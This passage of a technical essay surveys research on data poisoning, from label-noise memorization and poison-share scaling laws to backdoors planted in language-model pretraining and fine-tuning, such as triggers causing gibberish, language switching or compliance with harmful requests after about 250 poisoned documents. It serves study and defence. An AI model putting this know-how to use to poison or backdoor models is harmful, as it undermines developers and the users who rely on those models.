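*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) proves that early learning followed by memorization occurs even in simple linear models, so this order of learning cannot explain why deep networks resist poison better than linear models do. It also protects only developers who stop training early.

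How easily a network memorizes label errors also depends on the kind of error. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compares random label errors on CIFAR images with the same number of errors by human annotators. Networks memorized the human errors more easily, probably because people tend to mislabel ambiguous images. An attacker can choose errors that are even harder to separate from the real pattern.

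### A wrong neighbour and an extreme point

The third premise is easiest to see in a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, which fits its training set perfectly because it gives each input the label of the closest training example. Suppose two classes are so far apart that the classifier makes no mistakes when trained on clean data, and 3% of the training labels are then flipped at random. Each flipped example changes the predictions only for inputs that are closer to it than to any other training example, so the classifier mislabels about 3% of test points.

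By contrast, a line fitted by least squares has too few parameters to fit a poisoned point without changing its other predictions. Suppose 100 clean points are spread evenly from x = −1 to x = 1, all with y = 0, so that the best line is flat. Adding one point at x = 10, y = 10 tilts the line to a slope of about 0.74 and changes almost every prediction.

According to the overparameterization argument, a deep network is more like the nearest-neighbour classifier than like the line. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, provide terms for testing this. They study how a learner's test error changes as the training set grows without limit while the level of random noise stays fixed. With K equally common classes, there are three possibilities.

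| Type of overfitting | Test error in the limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | The lowest achievable | A vote among k nearest neighbours, with k growing like log n |
| Tempered | Above the lowest achievable but better than guessing | One nearest neighbour |
| Catastrophic | 1 − 1/K, the same as guessing | Some models with about as many parameters as examples |

Voting helps because the vote is wrong only when several neighbours are wrong at once. With 3% of labels flipped, a vote among three neighbours is wrong about 0.26% of the time, and a vote among five about 0.03%.

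The three categories describe how learners respond to random noise, and a learner can be benign in this sense and still be easy to poison. The least-squares line, for example, is benign when the true relationship is a straight line, because random errors cancel as the data grow, but a single well-placed point can ruin it.

### How much a memorized error costs a deep network

Mallinar and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a network similar to ResNet-18 but wider, to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 until it fitted every label. Test error rose with the share of flipped labels, and adding more data did not remove the extra error, so the network was tempered. In their classification experiments, the relationship between flipped labels and test error approached a straight line with a slope of one. At that slope, flipping 3% of the labels adds about three percentage points of error, as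 it does for a one-nearest-neighbour classifier. Nobody has yet explained the slope theoretically.

This is a useful baseline for poisoning, because it puts random flipping almost exactly at Suya and colleagues' threshold for an effective attack.

In practice, random label flipping can do much less damage. Lu and colleagues found that with 3% of labels flipped, ResNet-18 lost only 0.16 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. One possible reason is that their attacks add altered copies of training images to an intact clean set. If the flipped images were such copies, each image also appeared with its correct label, and the network could not fit both labels.

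Memorization also did little harm to test accuracy in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026), where networks learned to tell cats from dogs with random labels on about a fifth of the training images. In one set of runs, all five architectures fitted every random label while their test error stayed close to its lowest value during training. But the fully connected networks in the *Information Budget* experiments lost accuracy as they memorized, so the harm depends on the network and the data.

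A common explanation for why networks can memorize poisoned points without changing other predictions is that training favours the simplest of the many networks that fit the data. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity, a property of one fitted model, to good performance on new data. The third premise is therefore an observation about particular networks, without a general theoretical guarantee.

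### Random labels that cancel out

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* that networks can learn well even when many randomly labelled examples are added to the training set for each clean one. A convolutional network reached 91% accuracy on MNIST with 100 random labels per clean label. On CIFAR-10, a 101-layer ResNet reached 85% with ten per clean label. On ImageNet, an 18-layer ResNet placed the right class among its top five guesses 70% of the time with five per clean label.

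Memorization does not explain these results, because no network can fit conflicting labels on identical images. Most of the random labels went to repeated copies of the clean images, so each MNIST image appeared about 101 times, on average with 11 correct labels and ten for each wrong class. The correct label was still the most common, and the gradients from the others largely cancelled.

In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022), Priebe, Huang and colleagues prove that if a network's estimated class probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow, it eventually classifies as well as possible despite random flips of up to (K − 1)/K of the labels, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes, that is 90%. Mallinar and colleagues' fully fitted networks do not appear to meet that condition, since their extra error persisted as the data grew.

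Wrong labels cancel out only if they are spread across classes. Rolnick and colleagues tested this on MNIST with 20 noisy labels per clean one, making some wrong classes more likely than others. Accuracy stayed high until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the correct one.

Another of their experiments supports the third premise more directly. They added images of random pixels with random labels to CIFAR-10, and accuracy did not fall at any ratio they tried. Mislabelled images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes, did about half as much damage as mislabelled CIFAR-10 images. The examples least like the real data did the least harm, whereas points far from the rest distort a least-squares line the most.

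### Why networks memorize, and who can exploit it

Memorizing single examples can be worth the risk. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, measures how far a network has memorized the label of example i as

P(correct on i, trained with i) − P(correct on i, trained without i),

where "correct" means matching the given label, even if that label is wrong. A value near 1 means that the network could not have inferred the label from the other examples.

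Feldman's explanation is that real data contain many rare subgroups, such as an unusual bird species photographed from an odd angle. If the training set contains only one example of a subgroup, there is no way to tell from the data whether similar inputs will appear again, but ignoring all such examples increases error. He works through a case with 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 training examples, where the i-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subgroup, and a learner that fits them poorly has an error rate about seven percentage points above the best possible rate of about 15%.

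The same reasoning applies to some wrong labels. A network should memorize the label of an example unlike any other if that label is more likely right than wrong. But if a mislabelled example resembles many correctly labelled ones, the network can infer the right label from them, and memorizing the wrong one may do harm.

Targeted attacks rely on the network's tendency to fit even a single example. Memorizing a poisoned point without changing other predictions limits indiscriminate damage, but it also makes targeted damage precise and hard to notice.

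Developers can suppress memorization, but doing so lowers accuracy. Feldman cites networks trained with differential privacy, which strictly limits the influence of any one example. These networks reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for the same networks trained without differential privacy. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) finds a similar trade-off for backdoors in CIFAR image classifiers, where stronger regularization made the backdoor less successful but always lowered test accuracy.

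Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, use a model with a single artificial neuron to calculate how flexibility helps an attacker. If the neuron can only combine fixed features, an attacker who cuts the poisoned share of the data a hundredfold must make the trigger ten times stronger. If it can learn a feature that detects the trigger, the trigger only needs to be about three times stronger. In both cases, poisoning a small share of the data barely changes accuracy on clean inputs.

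Memorized examples may also affect predictions outside their own neighbourhood. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can combine rare features it has memorized separately to handle inputs that contain both. If so, a memorized error could also affect predictions on new combinations, although the paper is about the benefits of memorization.

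### Poison placed to reach many inputs

Even the nearest-neighbour classifier is robust only to scattered errors. If all 3,072 pixel values in a class of images vary independently and by the same amount around the class average, the squared distance between two images is typically twice the squared distance from either one to the average. A single mislabelled point placed at the average is therefore closer to almost every new image of that class than any genuine training image is, so memorizing it makes the classifier get nearly the whole class wrong. The effect would be weaker on real images, which vary in far fewer independent ways.

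Optimized poison also causes more than isolated errors in deep networks. On CIFAR-10, the attacks by Lu and colleagues and by Engstrom and colleagues lowered accuracy by roughly two to six times as much as the one-for-one rule predicts. The attackers designed the poisoned images together so that the images' effects on the weights added up instead of cancelling.

Coordination also weakens the second premise. A feature shared by many poisoned images is a pattern, and the network may learn it as early as it learns the genuine patterns. The 2022 attack also left every label unchanged, so its images were not exceptions in the sense of being mislabeled.

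Memorization therefore explains the weakness of random label flipping much better than it explains the resistance to optimized poison. It may still contribute to that resistance by letting a network fit some poisoned images without their fully affecting its other predictions, but accuracy figures alone aren't enough to determine how often that happens.

### Whether wider networks resist better

If spare capacity protects a network, widening its layers should make it harder to poison. Arpit and colleagues tested a related prediction by varying the number of neurons in two-layer networks on MNIST. With clean data, performance was close to its best at 4,096 neurons per layer, but with noisy examples in the training set, the best performance required a wider network. They suggest that extra capacity lets a network fit noise without interfering with what it learns from real data. On CIFAR-10,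 they saw the same trend when they replaced images with noise, but no relationship between capacity and accuracy when they randomized labels.

*Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* (2022) later found that wider models had lower test loss when there was little label noise relative to the number of examples. With more noise, test loss fell at first and then rose as width increased. Training only some of the weights could help.

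All of this concerns random noise. The optimized attacks were not tested on networks that differed only in width, and comparisons between architectures give mixed results. On CIFAR-10, the larger ResNet-18 lost less accuracy to random label flipping than Lu and colleagues' small convolutional network did, but more to their 2022 attack, which more than doubled ResNet-18's error and raised the small network's by only about 14%. The two networks also differ in depth and layout, so size may not explain these results.

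A theorem about linear models points the other way from the capacity argument. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) considers linear and logistic regression with D parameters, H honest examples and P poisoned ones, where the learner combines gradients with a rule meant to limit outliers. If the honest inputs have no preferred direction, poisoners can steer the model to any target once

P/H ≥ 13/√D.

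A poison ratio of 3% is then enough for a model with about 188,000 parameters, and 1% is enough for one with 1.7 million, because extra parameters give the attacker more directions to exploit. However, the theorem requires far more honest examples than parameters, about 14 billion examples for the smaller model, so it does not apply to a model that can memorize its training set.

### Models that see each example about once

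Language models typically pass over most of their training text only about once and do not fit all of it, so the first premise fails for them. This can make random errors less harmful. Mallinar and colleagues trained two copies of one network on handwritten digits, some with flipped labels. The copy trained for a single pass approached zero test error as the data grew, while the copy trained until it fitted every label did not. The first copy had learned the pattern shared across the data but had not yet memorized the flipped labels.

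This protection comes from averaging over many clean examples rather than from storing poison harmlessly, and it works only against errors that have little in common. If a phrase recurs in several hundred poisoned documents, a model can learn the pattern in one pass, as backdoors in language models show. Mallinar and colleagues tested only image and synthetic datasets of moderate size, so we don't know how far their result extends to language models.

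## How damage grows with the share of poison and the size of the dataset

A model trained for one pass over a large dataset averages the poison with many clean examples. How much this helps depends on whether the amount of poison grows with the dataset. If an attacker controls 100 web pages, those pages make up a smaller share of a web crawl as it grows, but an attacker who controls 1% of all pages keeps that share however many pages the developer collects.

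### Estimating an average from contaminated data

Suppose a developer wants to estimate the average of some quantity. The clean values scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker adds values of 10, the largest value the developer's checks accept. If poison makes up a share λ of the data, it shifts the estimated average by 10λ. The table compares an attacker who adds 100 values with one whose values always make up 1% of the data. The last column gives the typical error from chance alone.

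| Clean values | Shift from 100 poisoned values | Shift from a 1% share | Typical chance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.099 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.001 |

If the number of poisoned values is fixed, ten times more clean data makes the shift about ten times smaller, while the chance error shrinks only about threefold. The two are equal at a million clean values, and beyond that the poison causes less error than chance does. If the share of poisoned values is fixed, the shift stays at 0.10 however much data is collected, while the chance error shrinks toward zero. At a million values, the poison causes a hundred times more error than chance does.

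Dilution works here only because no poisoned value can exceed 10. Without that limit, the attacker could make up for a shrinking share of poison by using more extreme values, as is possible in least-squares regression.

### A fixed share sets a floor on the error

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, derive the same pattern for linear regression. "Model collapse" is the decline in quality of models trained on the output of other models. Their definition of synthetic data is broader, however, and covers any training data whose distribution differs from that of the test data, so the result also applies to some kinds of poison. With d features and n training examples, of which a share λ follows a wrong labelling rule, the test error is approximately

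σ²d/n + λ²c².

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels, and c² is the average squared difference between the wrong rule's labels and the right ones. If λ is fixed, more data shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. If the number of wrongly labelled examples is fixed instead, λ falls as 1/n and the second term falls as 1/n², faster than the first.

According to the paper's abstract, synthetic data can cause collapse even at 1% of the training set. Collapse here means that extra data eventually stops reducing the error, which may already be very low by then. With σ² = c² = 1 and 100 features, a 1% share adds an error of 0.0001. The ordinary error is 0.1 at 1,000 examples and reaches 0.0001 only at a million. The wrong rule in this theory is also random, and its inputs look like genuine ones. An attacker who chose the rule and the inputs could do more harm with the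 same share.

In experiments with two-layer networks on MNIST, Dohmatob and colleagues mixed true labels with noisy synthetic labels from another network. As the synthetic share rose, extra data helped less and the error eventually levelled off. They also trained GPT-2 language models on simple children's stories, some written by another GPT-2 model. The synthetic stories slowed the improvement from extra data, and the researchers expect it to level off eventually. A developer who knows which examples are synthetic can give them less weight, and in the researchers' linear model the best weight is close to zero when there is plenty of real data. A victim of poisoning, however, usually doesn't know which examples to discard.

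*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) describes a process in which each new model trains on the original real data and the output of all earlier models. This process can avoid model collapse even though synthetic data eventually make up nearly the whole training set. But those synthetic data come from models fitted to real data, so they are far more accurate than what an attacker would add.

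### Why a tenth of the poison can do a hundredth of the damage

The poison in the regression formula adds error in proportion to the square of its share. The same is true of any model whose loss is smooth and curves upwards in every direction from its minimum. By the influence formula, a small poison ratio ε shifts the trained parameters by about −εH⁻¹g. The clean loss J is flat at its minimum, so a small shift δ has no first-order effect on it:

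J(θ(0) + δ) ≈ J(θ(0)) + ½ δᵀHδ.

Substituting δ = −εH⁻¹g gives an added clean loss of

½ ε² gᵀH⁻¹g.

Cutting the poison tenfold therefore cuts the damage about a hundredfold. In the one-parameter example with h = 1 and a poisoned point at 12, the clean loss rises by 2.66 at 30% poison, 0.042 at 3% and 0.00045 at 0.3%. The first tenfold cut reduces the damage 63-fold and the second 95-fold. The reduction approaches 100-fold as the ratio gets smaller.

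If this quadratic law held for deep networks, a little crude poison in a large web crawl would hardly matter. But the law assumes that the attacker uses the same kind of poison at every ratio, and gradient canceling designs new poison for each one. When the ratio rose from 3% to 10%, the damage to ResNet-18 rose by only a fifth, whereas the law would have predicted an elevenfold increase. Because pixel values were not limited, the attack could give each poisoned image a larger gradient when there were fewer of them, so g grows as ε shrinks. At 3%, the attack had also already done most of the damage that reaching its target model would do, which left little room for an increase.

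The damage from random label errors does not always follow the law either. In Mallinar and colleagues' fully fitted networks, flipping a tenth as many labels would reduce the damage only about tenfold. The law's derivation does not apply to such networks because they have many flat directions.

### Perplexity after poisoned pretraining

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured how damage to language models grows with the share of poison in the pretraining data, the general text on which a model first learns to predict the next token. They compared each poisoned model with a clean one that had the same architecture, number of training tokens and schedule, testing both on clean text.

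Their measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. They define the damage Δ as the relative increase in perplexity:

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1.

If poison raises perplexity from 20 to 21, Δ is 5%.

The clean text came from C4, a filtered web crawl. The poison consisted of short chat exchanges in which the user's message was one rare character repeated ten times. The assistant replied with random text in one version and with a French translation of the beginning of an English document in the other. Halder and colleagues kept all the clean documents and inserted these exchanges at random positions until the exchanges made up the chosen share of the tokens. They used larger shares than most backdoor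 research does because they wanted to measure a loss of general quality.

The models ranged from 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters. A rule from earlier research set the amount of training text for each size, from 8.7 billion tokens for the smallest model to 16.5 billion for one with 774 million parameters. The paper lists 39.9 billion tokens for the largest model, about twice what the rule gives, so comparisons between it and the smaller models need some caution.

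The damage approximately followed a power law,

Δ ≈ C·λᵃ,

in which the exponent a was not a whole number. With an exponent of 2, a tenfold cut in poison reduces the damage a hundredfold. With 1.5 it reduces the damage 32-fold, and with 1 only tenfold. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the law is a straight line with slope a and intercept log C. Both changed during training. When Halder and colleagues compared models at the end of the training length set by the rule, both the slope and the intercept rose with model size.

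A higher intercept means more damage at large shares, but a steeper slope means the damage shrinks faster as the share falls. As an invented example, suppose a small model has C = 1 and a = 1 and a large one has C = 2 and a = 1.3. Poison damages the large model more than the small one when it exceeds about 10% of the data, and less below that. The trend therefore does not show that larger models are more fragile at every share.

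Some of the damage may also come from the loss of clean text. Both models trained on the same total number of tokens, so at a 10% share the poisoned one had 10% less clean text. That would probably raise its perplexity slightly even if the poison did no harm. This effect would be roughly proportional to λ and would pull the exponent towards 1. Comparing the poisoned model with a clean one trained on 10% less text would separate the two effects.

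The poison was not optimized to do damage either. The strange replies always followed the same unusual message, so a model could learn them as a separate pattern and continue to predict ordinary text. Poison designed to disrupt ordinary predictions might produce a different exponent as well as a larger C.

### How heavy-tailed data could change the exponent

Halder and colleagues prove that damage can grow only as a whole-number power of λ, generally λ², if the loss depends smoothly enough on the poison and the clean minimum has curvature in every direction. An exponent such as 1.3 is therefore possible only when at least one of these conditions fails. They explain such exponents using heavy-tailed data, in which rare, very large values carry much of the information.

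The analysis uses a simplified regression problem where each example provides information about only one parameter. The probability that a clean example's size exceeds t is t^(−q). With q = 2, one example in 100 is larger than 10, and one in 10,000 is larger than 100. The learner caps the size of each example's contribution at τ. A high cap preserves the information in rare examples but also gives each poisoned example more influence, so the best cap depends on how much poison there is.

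If there are far more examples than parameters, every parameter has many clean and many poisoned examples. Capping shifts its estimate by about τ^(−(q−1)) and poison shifts it by about λτ. Leaving out constants, the error is

(τ^(−(q−1)) + λτ)².

It is smallest when τ is about λ^(−1/q), where it grows as λ^(2 − 2/q).

The result is different if the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of examples. Each parameter then has only a few clean examples, and a single poisoned one can ruin its estimate, adding an error of about τ². The share λ only determines how many parameters this happens to, so the error is

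τ^(−q) + λτ².

The best cap is now about λ^(−1/(q+2)), and the error grows as λ^(q/(q+2)). The table gives both cases for q = 2, with all constants set to 1.

| Poison share (λ) | Best cap, ample data | Error, ample data | Best cap, few examples per parameter | Error, few examples per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.04 | 3.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.1% | 32 | 0.004 | 5.6 | 0.063 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.0004 | 10 | 0.02 |

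A tenfold cut in poison reduces the error tenfold when data is ample (an exponent of 1), but only about threefold when there are few examples per parameter (an exponent of ½). In the paper's simulations with q = 2, the exponent moved between these two values with the ratio of parameters to examples. As q grows and extreme values become rarer, the two exponents approach 2 and 1, so the error approaches the quadratic law only when each parameter has plenty of clean data.

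The results for this regression problem are proven, but their link to language models is a hypothesis. Halder and colleagues suggest that training time acts as the cap. Because training is slow in flat directions, stopping after a given time excludes the flattest ones. Longer training learns more of the clean signal in flat directions, but also lets poison shift the parameters further along them.

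For this to produce a power law, the curvatures must include a heavy tail of nearly flat directions. Halder and colleagues found evidence of such a tail, with an exponent of about 0.33, in a model with 168 million parameters. If the other unknown quantities take the neutral values the paper proposes, this gives a ≈ 1.14, so a tenfold cut in poison would reduce the damage about 14-fold.

Those other quantities include how strongly the clean signal and the poison each act on the flat directions, and nobody has measured them. The account also describes only a short stretch of late training, and assumes that the experiments ran for about as long as the two effects take to balance. Halder and colleagues call the mechanism plausible but not established. They also warn that the exponent may change at very small shares, so we cannot use their fitted law to estimate how much general damage a few hundred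 poisoned documents would do among billions of clean ones.

### Wrong answers in a student's training data

Poison can make up a much larger share of the data when one company controls the source. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". Companies that sell access to a teacher often forbid this, and could spoil some of its answers to discourage it. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested this defence with Qwen3-14B as the teacher and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student.

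The student trained on 10,000 answers covering mathematics, programming and open-ended requests. Jiang replaced a random 5%, 15% or 30% of the correct answers with plausible but wrong ones generated by the teacher. The table gives the student's results on 500 mathematics problems (MATH-500), 164 programming problems (HumanEval+) and 80 multi-turn conversations that another model marked out of ten (MT-Bench).

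| Share of wrong answers | Mathematics (%) | Programming (%) | Conversation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 |
| 5% | 66.6 | 91.5 | 7.84 |
| 15% | 65.6 | 89.0 | 7.75 |
| 30% | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 |

Even at 30% poison, the mathematics score fell by only 1.2 points, or six problems, while the programming score rose by four problems. The conversation score fell with every increase in poison, but most of the drop had already occurred at 5%. Raising the share sixfold, from 5% to 30%, made the drop only about 1.6 times as large, far less than if damage grew with the square of the share or even in proportion to it. That further fall of 0.21 could be noise, because paraphrasing the teacher's answers without making them deliberately wrong changed the conversation score by between −0.12 and +0.21.

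The programming result may be due more to weak poison than to the student's resistance to it. When Jiang scored the teacher's own answers with 30% of them spoiled, the programming score fell by only about 1%, so much of the supposedly wrong code must have worked. The mathematics poison lowered the teacher's score by about 24%, yet the student's performance hardly declined.

One reason is that the student was already competent. Jiang fine-tuned it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals fixed, so the student did not have to learn mathematics from the poisoned answers. But the same training cut the student's mathematics score from 67.8% to 31.4% when Jiang removed the reasoning from all the answers and left only the results. The intact answers in the poisoned sets therefore probably protected the student, although missing reasoning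 and wrong reasoning may harm it in different ways.

### How much poison any defence could tolerate

All these measurements concern particular kinds of poison. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, ask how much poison would defeat every possible training method. They conjecture that if the most efficient method needs n clean examples to classify a certain input reliably, no method can tolerate more than N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N, up to a constant factor.

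If n is 500 and N is 50,000, the limit is on the order of 100 examples, or 0.2%. If N rises to five million, the limit is about 10,000, still 0.2%. More data therefore raises the number of poisoned examples a developer can tolerate but not the share. Inputs that are harder to learn have a larger n, so the tolerable share is smaller for them.

The limit comes from the difficulty of telling two possibilities apart. Suppose the correct label for a photograph differs between two versions of the world, and only one training example in 500 reveals which version is real. A learner needs about 500 clean examples to find out. An attacker needs to alter only about one example in 500 to make data from one version look like data from the other, and then no learner can tell which version is real.

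Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture in several simple settings. In one, the examples already form a separate cluster for each class, and the learner only has to find out which label belongs to which cluster. In another, no input provides information about any other, so the learner has to memorize each label. They also prove it for classes that form round, normally distributed clouds. It remains unproven for realistic tasks.

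If the conjecture is right, a defence called Deep Partition Aggregation comes within a constant factor of the limit. It divides the training set into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions by vote. Each poisoned example enters only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

Suppose a developer splits 50,000 images into 250 parts of 200 and trains one model on each. For one photograph, 150 models vote "dog" and 60 vote "cat". Each poisoned image can move at most one vote from "dog" to "cat", which reduces the lead of 90 by two. An attacker who adds 44 images therefore cannot change the result, however well designed the images are.

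However, each model sees only 200 images and is less accurate than one trained on the full set. If a model needs about n examples to classify the photograph, the developer can divide a dataset of N examples into about N/n parts, so the defence can tolerate roughly N/n poisoned examples. Methods that learn from fewer examples allow more parts. Wang and colleagues improved data augmentation, which trains a model on varied copies of its images. This doubled the number of poisoned examples that the defence could provably tolerate on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on a set of German traffic signs, without losing accuracy.

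### Why a low limit is compatible with weak attacks

If an efficient learner needed 5,000 images to classify a typical CIFAR-10 photograph reliably, the lethal dose under the conjecture would be on the order of ten images in a training set of 50,000. Researchers have added 1,500 poisoned images and often lowered a deep network's accuracy by only a few points. These results don't contradict the conjecture, because it describes a much more powerful attacker.

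That attacker knows the true data distribution and can remove clean examples as well as add poisoned ones. The conjecture is also only that harmful poison exists, and finding it may take more computation than any real attacker has. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the attackers could not remove clean images selectively and had to find their poison by imperfect optimization.

The conjecture also applies to only one input at a time. An amount of poison that changes the model's label for one photograph may leave thousands of others unaffected, but an indiscriminate attacker has to use the same poison to cause errors on many of them. That could take far more poison than changing the label of any one photograph, especially if different photographs depend on different training examples.

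Developers therefore can't use a worst-case limit to predict how much a real attack would lower accuracy, nor can they conclude from weak attacks that a model is safe. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier result that is more reassuring about large datasets. If the number of poisoned examples grows more slowly than the dataset, so that their share tends to zero, a suitable learner can withstand the poisoning. Ordinary training of a deep network has no such guarantee, and an attacker who wants to change the response to a single trigger may need far fewer examples than one who wants to lower accuracy in general.

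## A fixed number of poisoned documents in language model pretraining

The first experiments on poisoning language model pretraining could not show whether a backdoor needs a fixed share of the training text or a fixed number of poisoned documents. If a fixed number is enough, a larger corpus gives the attacker more places to plant the documents without requiring more of them.

### Budgets measured as percentages

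In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) let their attacker poison 0.1% of the training tokens, or one billion in every trillion. A percentage suited their way of estimating how much data an attacker could poison. Earlier research had found that someone could tamper with at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's text by timing edits to coincide with its public snapshots. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of their corpus, so an attacker could poison a little under 0.3% of the corpus through Wikipedia alone.

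They trained models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then trained them further to act as chat assistants, a step known as post-training. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training. The simplest attack, which made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, still worked when the poison made up only 0.001% of the tokens.

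Every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the share and amount of poison always changed together. If an attack's success depends on the share, the attacker needs more poison for a larger corpus. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in later experiments.

### Seventy-two models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while the corpus grew, to separate the effect of their number from the effect of their share of the corpus. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on the standard 20 or so tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight set-ups, they placed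 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data, and they ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a long run of random tokens. To test a model, Souly and colleagues prompted it with the openings of 300 unseen documents, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of its output. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity increased by more than 50 when the trigger was present.

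With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed at every size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The table shows their share of each corpus and the number of documents needed for a fixed share of 0.001%.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.001% share |
|---|---|---|---|
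| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 71 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 238 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 833 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1,548 |

Poisoning with 100 documents failed to backdoor the smallest model, even though they made up 0.0014% of the tokens in its corpus. That is nearly nine times the share that 250 documents made up in the largest model's corpus, where the attack succeeded. The share of poisoned tokens alone therefore cannot determine whether the attack works.

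Souly and colleagues tested only three counts of poisoned documents, so the number needed could still vary between 100 and 250 as models grow. Any variation is probably small, because the backdoor also emerged at similar stages of training, after each model had seen about the same number of poisoned documents.

Larger models also learn more from each example, which might have offset the extra clean text. The runs on half and double the usual data help rule this out. They varied the amount of clean text fourfold without changing the model, and the attack worked about equally well.

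### Gibberish after a trigger, ordinary text otherwise

This attack is a backdoor, because the model writes gibberish only when the trigger appears. Souly and colleagues call it a denial-of-service attack, which sounds like indiscriminate poisoning.

The measurements show that the damage was largely confined to prompts with the trigger. The rise of 200 in perplexity is the difference between the same model's outputs with and without the trigger, so it would be close to zero if the poison had made all of the model's writing equally bad. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a different backdoor in a model with 6.9 billion parameters, and none of its scores on eight standard benchmarks changed by more than one percentage point. In the earlier study, Zhang and colleagues made their models produce gibberish for up to 100% of prompts with the trigger, while the models' answers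 to ordinary prompts were indistinguishable in perplexity from those of clean models.

Backdoor researchers regard this precision as part of a successful attack. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) list "clean performance" among their measures of an attack and say that a poisoned model should perform similarly to the original on ordinary data to avoid suspicion.

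The 250-document result is therefore not evidence that 250 documents can make a language model worse in general. Halder and colleagues measured that kind of damage and found that it shrank roughly as a power law as the poison's share of the training data fell.

### Batches, later clean training and fine-tuning

Full pretraining runs are expensive, so Souly and colleagues studied other factors by resuming training from saved checkpoints of Pythia, a public family of models. Here the backdoor made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German after the trigger. Between 0.1% and 5% of the data was poisoned, and the success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

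The model needed to see more poisoned examples for the attack to work when each batch contained a higher share of them, such as half rather than a tenth. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate updates, since a batch produces only one update however many poisoned examples it contains. A real attacker's documents would rarely share a batch, so this should matter little in real attacks.

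The stage of training made little difference. Souly and colleagues took checkpoints from about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through, and near the end, and trained each on a few entirely poisoned batches. At the same learning rate, all three had acquired the backdoor after four batches.

Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. How fast it faded depended on how the poison had been mixed in. Because they compared only three mixtures, Souly and colleagues draw no conclusion about which kind makes the backdoor last longest.

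Much the same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. In GPT-3.5-turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for the language-switch backdoor to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The success of a second backdoor, which made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

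In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples needed grew slightly with the size of the dataset. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula in which this number grows like the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. By that formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number needed for an 80% success rate by about 17%. They warn that other formulas would fit nearly as well, so this one is not a safe guide to much larger datasets.

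### Why a count might be enough

A likely explanation is that clean text does not contradict the backdoor. If the trigger is a string that hardly anyone writes, almost every document that contains it is poisoned, and adding clean documents gives the model almost no further evidence about what follows the trigger. By contrast, poison meant to make the model worse at ordinary text has to compete with all the clean documents in the corpus.

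The one-parameter example from earlier sections can be adapted to show the difference. Suppose the learner takes one step of size 0.01 for each example, starting from θ = 2, and each poisoned example pulls θ towards 12. If θ affects only what happens after the trigger, the clean loss has no curvature in θ (h = 0) and clean examples do not move it. After k poisoned examples, θ has covered a fraction

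1 − 0.99ᵏ

of the distance to 12, which depends only on the count. If θ also affects ordinary predictions, every clean example pulls it back towards 2. The table shows how far 250 evenly spaced poisoned examples have moved θ by the end of training in each case.

| Clean examples | Clean data do not constrain θ (h = 0) | Clean data constrain θ (h = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
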